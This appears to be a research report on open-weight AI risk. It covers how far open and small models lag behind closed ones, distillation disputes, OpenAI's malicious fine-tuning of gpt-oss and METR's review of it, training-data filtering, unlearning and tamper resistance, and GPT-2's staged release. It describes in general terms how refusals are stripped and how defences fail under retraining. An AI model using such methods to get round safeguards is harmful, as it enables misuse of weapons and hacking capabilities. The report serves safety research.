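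AISI has the best evidence that the gap has narrowed recently, because it compared its new results with its own earlier, similar tests. It measured a lag in hacking of 6 to 10 months in 2025 and 4 to 7 months in July 2026. Epoch AI's general estimates hardly changed between October 2025 and May 2026. Its May estimate of four months is well inside the October interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and the two estimates used slightly different methods.

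The lag seems to have fallen from more than a year for models at the level of GPT-4 to around half a year by 2025, and stayed close to that since. Open models may have narrowed the gap somewhat in hacking. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out after Epoch AI's general estimate of May 2026. A new estimate that included them could change this judgement, as could a closed model that jumped ahead the way o1 did.

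### What a lag in months leaves out

How long open models lag behind closed ones is a poor measure of their reliability. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most capable publicly released closed models did so in six and seven. An evaluator who recorded only when each model first succeeded would conclude that K3 had caught up. K3 also scored higher than Fable 5 on the combined tests that Cloutier and colleagues ran, but they still preferred Fable 5 for daily use, partly because of the tools Anthropic has built around it and partly because tests are an imperfect guide to real work.

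It also leaves out cost. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The price of one Opus 4.5 attempt would buy 71 with V4 Pro, which might make up for lower reliability, though not if V4 Pro gets stuck at the same step every time. Short tasks that both models always solved cost $12.50 each with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with V4 Pro. But open models aren't always cheaper. In 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones on cost as well as performance.

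Closed developers may also have unreleased models that are better than the ones anyone has measured. After OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it waited 218 days to release it. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, as Cloutier and colleagues assume for the sake of argument, 114 days passed before the public got Fable 5. Open models would have been several months further behind if compared with the models these companies had internally. Open developers also hold models back for testing, but Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by only two weeks.

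For misuse, however, the tests can overstate how far open models trail. CAISI and AISI tested the American models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off, to find out the most they could do. A criminal who signs up for the public version has to get past those safeguards, so that version may be less helpful for an attack than an open model that scores lower.

A lag also doesn't show whether a model is good enough for a particular job or capable of a particular harm. A programmer who checks every line may be happy with an open model at the level of last year's Claude Sonnet 4.5, however far ahead the newest closed model is. UK AISI and CAISI judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. It will still be able to do that if closed models move two years ahead, unless those companies improve their defences.

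## How quickly does frontier capability reach models that run on one machine?

On public tests, the best models that fit on one gaming graphics card have been roughly six to twelve months behind the best closed models. A size limit therefore restricts what an open model can do this year, but next year's model of the same size will be better. In Epoch AI's data, Mistral 7B, from autumn 2023, scored 18% on GPQA Diamond, worse than guessing among four answers. An 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek scored 61% in May 2025. A company that promised in 2023 never to publish a model above 8 billion parameters could have released both.

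Small models improve partly because developers train them on far more text. Training data per active parameter in open models grew about threefold a year between 2022 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. The extra training costs the developer money once but doesn't make the finished model harder to run. Better graphics cards and compression also let people run larger models at home.

### What fits on a gaming card

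In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best closed models with open ones that could run on a single NVIDIA card. It capped the open models at about 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and about 40 billion for the newer RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500.

According to the copy of Epoch AI's charts on Longterm Wiki, models that run on one machine lagged the frontier by six months on the Artificial Analysis index, seven on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro (a broad multiple-choice exam), and twelve on LMArena's user votes. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, just under the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had reached in December 2024.

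Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer than benchmarks suggest. The LMArena result is consistent with this, though voters there also reward style and friendliness, which have little to do with how dangerous a model is.

### Small models in 2026

Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3.8-27B on 14 August 2026, according to Genovese's *Qwen3.8-27B Benchmarks*. Qwen's model card compares it with Claude Opus 4.6, which came out six months earlier. The small model is ahead on 15 of the 19 tests for which the card gives both scores, and ten of those 15 involve images or screens.

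| Test | Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (programming) | 61.7 | 53.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work in a command line) | 73.0 | 78.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 89.2 | 91.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 30.8 | 40.0 |

The programming win is weaker than it looks because Qwen corrected faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro and retested the other models on the corrected version, but used the officially reported score for Opus 4.6. Two of the other wins are on tests that Qwen built itself.

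Qwen3.8-27B's GPQA score of 89.2% gives a rough check on the 2025 finding. In August 2025 the best model in Epoch AI's table, Grok 4, had 87%, and by February 2026 Opus 4.6 had 91.3%. Closed models therefore passed 89.2% between those dates, six to twelve months before Qwen3.8-27B's release. The scores come from different testers, but the lag is in the same range as a year earlier.

Meta's Muse Glimmer was released four days before Qwen3.8-27B and was much weaker on some tasks, scoring 51.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The lag between frontier models and those that run on one machine depends on the best small model anyone has published, so one company's caution does little to lengthen it.

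Glimmer is better evidence of how well compression works. According to Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the full-precision model needs 64 gigabytes of graphics memory. A version compressed to roughly four bits per weight fits in 24 gigabytes and loses about 1% on average across 15 benchmarks. It produces about 233 tokens a second on an RTX 5090 when a small helper model drafts tokens for it to check.

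Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* gives the model an independent score of 20 on a newer version of the index, against a median of 11 for comparable models. That score can't be compared with the 51 that GLM-5.2 got in June, because the tests have changed. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3.8-27B scores only 10. Reasoning also makes it slow. It took almost 29 minutes per task, nearly twice the median, though a patient attacker could probably tolerate that.

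Some people who work with local models expect slower progress. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) predicted that a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. Since GLM-5.2 was about three to seven months behind closed models, his forecast implies a total lag of about two years.

### How distillation makes small models stronger

A small model can get much of its skill from a larger one through distillation. A developer gives the larger model, called the teacher, many problems, and the teacher writes out its reasoning and an answer for each. Where the developer can check the answers, as in mathematics, it discards solutions with wrong answers. It then trains the small model, called the student, to reproduce the remaining reasoning and answers one token at a time.

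A developer that owns the teacher can also train the student to match the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token, which carries more information than the one token the teacher chose. It can also use the teacher to correct the student's own attempts at problems. Verdict reports that Meta used the first method on Muse Glimmer, with Muse Spark as the teacher, and the second in the last phase of training. That phase also included reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

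Reasoning should pass to a small model more easily than knowledge does. A few habits, such as splitting a problem into parts and checking the result, help with thousands of problems, so a modest number of examples can teach them. But the small model picks up only the facts that appear in its examples, and it has fewer weights to store them in than a large model does.

In the best-known case, DeepSeek used the outputs of its R1 model to train several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) includes results for these models.

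| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7B student scored less than 5 points below its teacher on MATH but 22 points below it on GPQA Diamond, which depends more on knowledge. Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA and at least a hundredfold on MATH. But the student also fell 24 points short on AIME, which needs little specialist knowledge. The usual claim that reasoning is easy to fit into small models is therefore only partly right, since they struggle with hard reasoning as well as with facts.

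Epoch AI would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of abilities. It also notes that OpenAI's "mini" models are often worse at recalling knowledge.

### The dispute over copying from closed models

Distilling a model requires only its answers, not its weights, so a company can try to distil a rival's closed model. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

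Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses and other request data, some of which led to specific researchers at DeepSeek. It also says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to a US House committee.

None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story. Fortune (2026) asked where to draw the line between such copying and standard industry practice. Anthropic calls distillation legitimate and widespread, since companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. It objects to the fake accounts and the breach of its terms.

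Anthropic's larger claim, that the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on American models, is harder to assess. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the claim and uses it to argue for limits on chip exports. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, or about 7,700 per exchange. Distilling R1 takes only about 4 billion. If DeepSeek's exchanges were as long as MiniMax's, it collected only about 1.2 billion tokens. Anthropic's count of exchanges therefore makes the claim plausible for MiniMax and rather weak for DeepSeek, although DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers, and grades may be more useful per token than other output.

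Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a company get close to frontier ability with several times less computing power, but not with ten times less, which is the gap many Chinese and open developers face. Its evidence is patchy. For instance, the open model Olmo 3 beat its peers with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one part of its training. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an investor's view, argues that distillation doesn't explain the whole Chinese lead in open models but does shorten the last, expensive stretch to the frontier. There doesn't seem to be an agreed estimate of how much distillation contributes.

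The dispute may matter less than it seems for models that run on one machine. Companies like Anthropic can ban accounts, but they can't stop anyone from distilling a large open model into a small one, and Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open allows this.

### Why estimates of efficiency differ

Estimates of how much more efficient training becomes each year range from about 3x to 60x. At 3x, a developer needs a third as much computing as the year before to train a model to the same level. Another estimate is about 6x, with wide uncertainty. The highest estimates, from 16x to 60x, apply to catching up with a level that another model has already reached.

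The choice of rate matters a lot over a few years. The computing needed for a dangerous ability would fall to a hundredth in just over four years at 3x a year and two and a half years at 6x, but in only 13 to 20 months at the catch-up rates.

A company that is catching up has the advantage of knowing the goal is reachable, and it can copy published methods and distil from existing models. It may also tune its model to the benchmarks, which inflates the measured gain. A reasoning model can make up for less training compute by reasoning for longer each time someone uses it, and an estimate that counts only training leaves out that extra compute.

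*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running a model at a given benchmark level fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Some of that fall came from better hardware and economic forces such as competition, so methods alone improved more slowly.

The catch-up rates are the most relevant to small open models, because the worry is about abilities that closed models have already shown. They are also the least certain. Reducing training compute doesn't necessarily mean a smaller model, because a developer can use less data instead.

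### A worked example

Suppose a closed model first reaches a dangerous level of some ability on 1 January 2027. If large open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, the range of Epoch AI's 2026 estimates for general ability and hacking, one would reach that level between May and August 2027. If models that run on one gaming card lag closed ones by a year, one would reach it in January 2028. These dates assume that developers publish as soon as they can, and that small models gain the dangerous ability as quickly as they have matched larger models' exam scores.

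| Stage | Date | Who could still stop misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model | January 2027 | The developer, which can watch requests and ban users |
| Large open model | May to August 2027 | Hosting companies, for customers who rent |
| One-machine model | January 2028 | Nobody who can see the requests |

On these assumptions, a rule that banned large open models but allowed small ones would delay the public release of the ability by five to eight months. With Osman's figure of 18 months between the second and third stages, the small model would arrive between November 2028 and February 2029, and the delay would be a year and a half.

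If a company published one 27-billion-parameter model every January, its models would cross the dangerous level of capability in 2028 without getting any bigger, so tracking their size would not reveal the increase in risk.

### Which dangers might not shrink

Abilities that need broad or obscure knowledge are the most likely to take longer to reach small models. Meta tested whether this is true of biology, the obvious candidate. The table, from NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* (2026), compares three small models with Kimi K3, which has nearly a hundred times as many parameters. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and ProtocolQA covers laboratory procedures.

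| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6-27B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 37.0% | 43.5% | 33.7% | 48.0% |
| WMDP, biology | 86.5% | 85.9% | 84.8% | 89.1% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 75.2% | 80.5% | 74.8% | 84.2% |
| ProtocolQA | 80.2% | 75.8% | 69.1% | 81.9% |

Kimi K3 scores highest in every row, but the best small model is never more than 5 points behind. On two further tests the gaps were about 6 and 8 points. These gaps are small for a hundredfold difference in size, which suggests that limiting people to small models would do little to limit their access to the kind of knowledge that written tests measure. The scores are weaker evidence about practical help in a laboratory, where the 2025 models made no significant difference to novices. Kimi K3 may also be weak in biology for its size, in which case a better large model would show a wider gap.

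A small model can partly make up for missing knowledge by looking things up. Meta built Glimmer to use tools, and it scored 74.6 on DeepSearch QA, a test of search-based research. An attacker could also fine-tune a small model on one subject, since making a single weapon doesn't require broad knowledge. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that the lighter kind of fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, needs only one 80-gigabyte data-centre card for Glimmer. Search and fine-tuning help more with written facts than with laboratory skills that nobody has written down.

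Hacking depends less on rare facts than biology does, because code and documentation are common in training data, and a model can test its attempts and try again. Hacking ability may therefore reach small models sooner. But hacking requires long chains of correct steps, and the models distilled from R1 show that small models fall behind on hard problems. Even GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller version of Z.ai's hacking-capable model, is eight times the size of the largest model that fits on an RTX 5090.

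## How can a developer find out the worst a model could do before releasing its weights?

To find out the worst an open model could do, a developer has to test the version an attacker could make from the weights as well as the version it plans to publish, because refusals in the published version can hide dangerous abilities. In one of OpenAI's tests for gpt-oss, a model writes long answers about the stages of making a biological weapon. The version OpenAI released scored zero because it refused to answer. But OpenAI had also retrained a copy to be as dangerous as possible, and that copy scored higher than the company's estimate of about 20% for human experts.

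Developers of open models had usually reported how often a model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) accept that refusal rates are useful but point out that these rates describe only the released version. The alternative they tested is malicious fine-tuning, in which the developer fine-tunes the model as an attacker would before releasing it, then measures how capable of harm it becomes.

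### How OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and at least a million dollars for computing. This attacker could collect specialist data and retrain gpt-oss, but could not build a model like it from scratch. The researchers played this role using OpenAI's own best training methods, which few real attackers would have. They worked only on gpt-oss-120b, the stronger of the two models.

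OpenAI's researchers first made a version of gpt-oss that almost never refused harmful requests. It did about as well as the original on general tests such as GPQA, so removing its refusals reduced its ability little or not at all. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on specialist biology questions with a web browser, and on hacking problems from security competitions with a command line. They left out a third danger that OpenAI tracks, AI that speeds up AI research, because gpt-oss was far from a dangerous level and a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

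The researchers compared the result with three open models, DeepSeek-R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. In the biology tests they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat.

| Biology test | What it measures | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Against open models |
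|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Know-how that experts rarely write down | 1 point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory instructions | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek-R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of making a weapon | Lower | Too close to call with all three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Working out why an experiment failed | Lower | Clearly higher |
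| Four tests from SecureBio (average) | Virology and other specialist biology | About the same | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek-R1-0528 with browsing |

OpenAI concluded that the altered model performed worse than o3, and that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to what open models could already do in biology.

The comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it sounds. On the four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the retrained model was about level with o3. People also disagree about how safe o3 was, and Greenblatt thought o3 might already give amateurs significant help.

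The evidence that gpt-oss added to what open models could already do comes mainly from TroubleshootingBench. PhD biologists wrote this test from procedures they had used in the lab that weren't available online, so a model couldn't have memorised the answers. Even the original gpt-oss did significantly better on it than the other open models. OpenAI created the test and was using it for the first time, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat the result.

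The other differences are small enough to be partly chance. SecureBio's virology test, for example, had 101 questions that didn't need images, so luck alone could move a score near 50% by almost 10 points in either direction. Averaging four tests reduces this noise but doesn't remove it.

The researchers also didn't retrain the rival models, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models could become. This makes gpt-oss look worse by comparison, which is the safer error when deciding whether a release adds to the danger. But the comparison doesn't show that the level of capability all these models had reached was safe.

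### Why the hacking version barely improved

Training on 264 competition problems hardly made gpt-oss better at hacking. On professional-level problems left out of the training, it improved by less than the margin of error and still scored below o3. None of the models, including o3, broke into any of five simulated networks without hints, though four of the networks were rated easy.

Wallace and colleagues explain that most of the gain in biology came from stopping the model's refusals and giving it a browser, and that neither helped in the hacking tests. The original gpt-oss had never refused in those tests, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. The model mostly failed for reasons that had little to do with security. It wasted time on slow commands, handled its tools badly and gave up on promising ideas too early.

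A real attacker can keep trying, so the researchers also estimated how much repetition would help. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Attempts by the same model tend to fail for the same reasons, though, so the researchers replaced k with k^α, where α allows for this overlap. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional problems. Someone searching public code for flaws on their own computers might be able to make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would probably attract attention long before reaching that number.

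An attacker with a better method could still get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. Wallace and colleagues say their training data were fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model simple tools, although other researchers had got better results by letting a model delegate parts of a task to helper models. They also didn't try training the model on the biology documents that OpenAI had removed from the original training data. A test like this can show that a model is dangerous, but a low score from one capable team doesn't mean that others couldn't make it dangerous.

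### What METR could check

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed OpenAI's method and published its account in October 2025. It did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI first showed METR an early draft of the study, a detailed description of the training data and transcripts from the tests. The preliminary results and transcripts came from o4-mini, a closed model, rather than gpt-oss. METR and other reviewers then questioned the researchers.

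OpenAI also limited what METR could recommend. A suggestion had to concern catastrophic risk, help reveal the model's dangerous abilities or add a test, and take no more than 14 working days to carry out. METR's non-disclosure agreement gave OpenAI approval over the published review. METR says it didn't change its conclusions, but OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the early draft and the published study.

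METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory instructions. It was the only one of the four biology tests OpenAI had been using on which o3 had not beaten the experts, so a model's score on it could decide whether OpenAI counted the model as "High". An earlier version of the test had overstated models' abilities, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. OpenAI also gave gpt-oss more training on similar material, made by having o3 plant errors in ordinary laboratory instructions.

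OpenAI also described its imagined attacker more clearly and published results that help show whether the model refused a task or couldn't do it. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six urgent recommendations and partly addressed the sixth. OpenAI counts nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR's table shows eight. OpenAI adopted five of the seven recommendations on drawing out the model's abilities, but only two of the six on extra tests.

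The most important gap was the threshold for calling a model "High". METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it makes a broad judgement based on test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but didn't share them or its reasons for them. Outsiders can therefore examine the scores, but they don't know what score would have stopped the release.

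OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider an attacker with more resources than the one in the study. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively and then publishes its own version. The start-up might mean no harm, but a much less capable person could download that version and build on it. The study's million-dollar attacker doesn't cover this case, because the person doing harm would not have paid for the expensive training.

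METR's account also doesn't discuss techniques that people might invent after the release. A new technique would usually work on newer open models too, so an attacker in late 2026 would probably rather start with GLM-5.3 than with gpt-oss. A technique would be more worrying if it raised existing models to a level no open model has reached. Every copy already downloaded could then become more dangerous, and tests run in 2025 would not have revealed that danger.

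In their opinion article *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call OpenAI's approach a "moving target" that depends on the company's own rules and lacks outside oversight. METR's review partly answers this complaint, because its advice changed the tests. But METR had no power to delay the release, and it never learned what result would have led OpenAI to cancel the release.

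OpenAI still did more than its competitors. It postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 for extra safety testing, and within weeks of its release DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations, according to Özcan and colleagues. In March 2026, Casper, O’Brien and colleagues wrote in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that they knew of no other leading open model whose developer had reported such a retraining test before release.

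### Inkling and Muse Spark Open

Thinking Machines, an AI company that also runs a fine-tuning service, later reported such a test in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which explains its decision to release two open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Neither model was at the frontier, so the company mainly asked whether publishing them would add to the risk from existing open models. It also considered whether their ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising them, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

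Thinking Machines began with its own tests, which covered weapons, hacking, other misuse, and harmful prompts in 17 languages. Each harmful prompt was paired with a similar but harmless one, so a model couldn't score well just by refusing everything on a sensitive subject.

Four outside organisations then tested Inkling before release. FAR.AI looked for dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for signs that the model might escape human control, such as scheming, sabotage or recognising that it was being tested. Scale AI tested general misuse, and Handshake AI tested how the models treated vulnerable people, including users at risk of suicide. None found that Inkling posed meaningfully more real-world risk than existing open models or, where safeguards were the issue, that its safeguards were clearly weaker.

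The outside testers had more direct access than METR, since they used the model itself while METR reviewed a method. They also covered more kinds of harm. But the retraining test seems to have been less demanding than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines describes making versions that complied with harmful requests and running them through its weapons and hacking tests. It doesn't mention training them to be better at biology or hacking, which was the second half of OpenAI's study. Thinking Machines found no new help for an attacker, but its test comes closer to measuring what Inkling could already do than what a determined attacker could train it to do.

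Thinking Machines named its outside testers and summarised their findings, but its post includes neither scores nor the names of the open models used for comparison. The company plans to publish a more detailed framework, including the conditions under which it would stop a release. OpenAI disclosed more, including its results, the models it compared and much of its method. It withheld the dangerous version of gpt-oss and the finer details of the training, which makes sense because publishing them would have saved attackers work.

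Much less is known about how Meta tested Muse Spark Open. When Meta released the model in October 2026, it said the model had met criteria drawn from its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, according to Mint. Mint doesn't give the criteria or any test scores, or mention outside testers or an attempt to retrain the model to do harm.

Meta has published more about its closed models. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, covers chemical and biological weapons, hacking and loss of control, the three areas for which Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* defines catastrophic outcomes. Meta judged the remaining risk acceptable for Muse Spark as used within Meta AI, its own service. That judgement doesn't automatically apply to a model people run and modify on their own machines. The later *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* also describes how Meta keeps its weights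 secure, a safeguard that is lost when it publishes them.

Mark Zuckerberg wrote in August 2026 that Meta's board would decide whether new models met safety criteria the board had approved, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr. Alexandr Wang has said that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Holding back the best model probably lowers the risk, but it doesn't show what an attacker could do with the one Meta published.

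*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI in several countries, found that safety practices differ greatly between developers and that no standards are widely adopted. When a developer says a model passed its criteria, the evidence may therefore be anything from a million-dollar retraining exercise to a list of refusal rates.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also try to reduce the harm a model could do in the worst case by changing what it learns. Language models gain most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses trillions of tokens of text. That knowledge is hard to remove later, and training a model to refuse requests leaves it in place. If the developer removes hazardous documents from the text before pretraining, the model never learns what they contain, and an attacker has to supply that information.

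The best-known experiments are in *Deep Ignorance*, which O'Brien and colleagues published in 2025. To save computing, they filtered the training text in several stages, with a quick check passing most documents and leaving the doubtful ones to a slower, more careful check. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. The resulting models knew much less about biological threats and kept their unrelated abilities. They also resisted thousands of steps of retraining, each a small adjustment of the weights.

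Casper and colleagues treat these results as a notable success and describe their limits in detail. Five of them also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, so they know the experiments well but aren't neutral judges. They cite other studies that reduced a model's knowledge of dangerous biology by filtering.

OpenAI had less encouraging results when it filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To test the effect of the cut, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which does about as well on general tests but was trained on the full biology datasets. They retrained both models to stop refusing requests. If the cut had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse in biology, but the two did about equally well.

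A likely explanation is that halving a dataset leaves most of its important facts in place, because a fact that appears in twenty documents will still appear in about ten. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work but may depend on the details, which are hard to compare because developers often don't say how much data they removed. Filtering seems to last best when it covers a whole field of science, and has worked less well for narrow scientific topics and for general behaviour such as toxic language.

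Although it was disappointing that removing half the data hardly hurt the model, Wallace and colleagues suggest this could mean an attacker would gain little by training it on more biology texts. But they didn't test this, and they also say that restoring the filtered documents might have made their dangerous version stronger.

A filtered model can fill gaps in its knowledge by looking things up, as a small model can. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models still answered questions about biological threats well when given a textbook or scientific paper that contained the answer. This matters for models built to search the web, and browsing was one of the main reasons gpt-oss improved in OpenAI's biology tests. But a model without background knowledge might be worse at finding and judging the right paper, as a person would be. Casper and colleagues knew of no study that had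 tested this directly in large models.

A capable model might also work out some of the missing knowledge from harmless texts. Nobody knows how large this effect is, or whether bigger models need more thorough filtering because they learn more from each document. A developer may not discover that a filter failed until after months of training, and then have to start again.

### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

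Filtering suits biology because much of its dangerous knowledge consists of specific findings. For instance, a model can't deduce the temperature at which a particular culture grows if the experimental result wasn't in its training data. Thinking Machines makes a similar argument and notes that such findings come from particular documents that a developer could leave out without affecting ordinary use.

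Hacking relies on skills that users do want. To find a security flaw, a model has to read code, understand what it does and notice where it fails, which is also how a programmer fixes a bug. A developer could remove articles about famous attacks from the training data, but removing code would ruin the model for one of its main uses. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones, and they give attacking and defending computer systems as their example.

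OpenAI's hacking tests suggest that the problem may be even harder. In these tests, gpt-oss failed mostly because it used its time poorly and stopped too soon. A later model could therefore become better at hacking just by getting better at long tasks in general, even if its developer added no documents about hacking to the training data. The open models that scored much higher on hacking in 2026 were also much better at ordinary programming, which fits this explanation, although their developers may also have trained them on security problems.

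### Training a model to resist changes

Some researchers try to protect the model after pretraining. In "unlearning", they train a finished model to lose particular knowledge. In tamper-resistant training, they may also repeatedly simulate an attacker's retraining and adjust the weights to make it less effective each time. Ideally, anyone who downloaded the model could still adapt it for marketing or medicine, but not for weapons.

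No method comes close to this yet. Casper and colleagues report that standard safety training and unlearning usually fail within dozens of steps of hostile retraining. Researchers who propose stronger defences often say their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other teams attack these defences, the best last only several hundred steps. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a single step can use many examples. Still, independent attackers have repeatedly broken methods that looked strong in the original tests.

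The more durable methods tend to make the model less fluent and less knowledgeable in general. That is a serious drawback for a developer whose competitors publish models without such defences, because most users will choose the better model.

Even having to retrain a model for thousands of steps may not deter an attacker, since Casper and colleagues estimate that this could take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The attacker in OpenAI's study had a budget of at least a million dollars. Collecting good training material might be a bigger obstacle than paying for the computing, particularly in biology, but nobody knows how big an obstacle it is. At best, these defences can make retraining too much trouble for an attacker.

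One unusual proposal is to teach a model false information about dangerous procedures instead of trying to make it forget the real ones. Someone who got past its refusals would then receive instructions that don't work. So far, models don't reliably keep these false beliefs when someone asks in a different way, and changing one belief can disturb others the developer wanted to keep.

Casper and colleagues suggest starting these defences during pretraining, running them for longer and preparing the model for more kinds of attack. Most research has covered only fine-tuning, although people can alter a model's weights in other ways. Better tests would make it harder for developers to rely on safeguards that stop only the attacks they have tried.

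Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may eventually reach OpenAI's "High" level, and that developers will probably need new safeguards to keep releasing models safely. For biology, a developer could already filter the training data thoroughly, then retrain a test copy on the removed documents, give it web access and measure how much of the dangerous capability returns. Developers have no comparable safeguard for hacking. If retraining shows that a model can carry out serious attacks, the only reliable precaution is to withhold the weights.

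## Does releasing models step by step make the series safer?

Releasing models in steps makes a series safer if people use the time between steps to find and fix problems, and if a bad enough finding would stop the next release. Developers have released language models in steps since 2019, but have rarely said in advance what finding would make them stop.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media, so it withheld the full model and published a much smaller one. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes this as an experiment in responsible disclosure. Over the next nine months, OpenAI published three larger versions. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from each of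 these three on a scale of 10.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI did between these releases. It gave four research groups early access to the larger models, under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. Besides the Cornell team, a group at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use GPT-2, one at the University of Oregon looked for biases, and one at the University of Texas tested whether software could recognise the model's text. OpenAI staff also watched websites and anonymous forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns.

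Solaiman and colleagues found people talking about misusing GPT-2 but nobody writing code to do it. The talk had declined by mid-May, and those involved seemed to know little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues admit that this kind of monitoring would miss skilled groups such as state-backed hackers, and they knew several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

Other findings were less comforting. The Middlebury group fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. In one group of readers, 72% found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. In August OpenAI said a detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate to work. The one it built identified about 95% of the full model's text.

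OpenAI published the full model anyway. It said it did so partly because it had found no strong evidence of misuse, and partly because the model's text was only slightly more credible than the August version's. Other developers had released larger models by then, and OpenAI said it was finishing the plan to give the field a complete test case.

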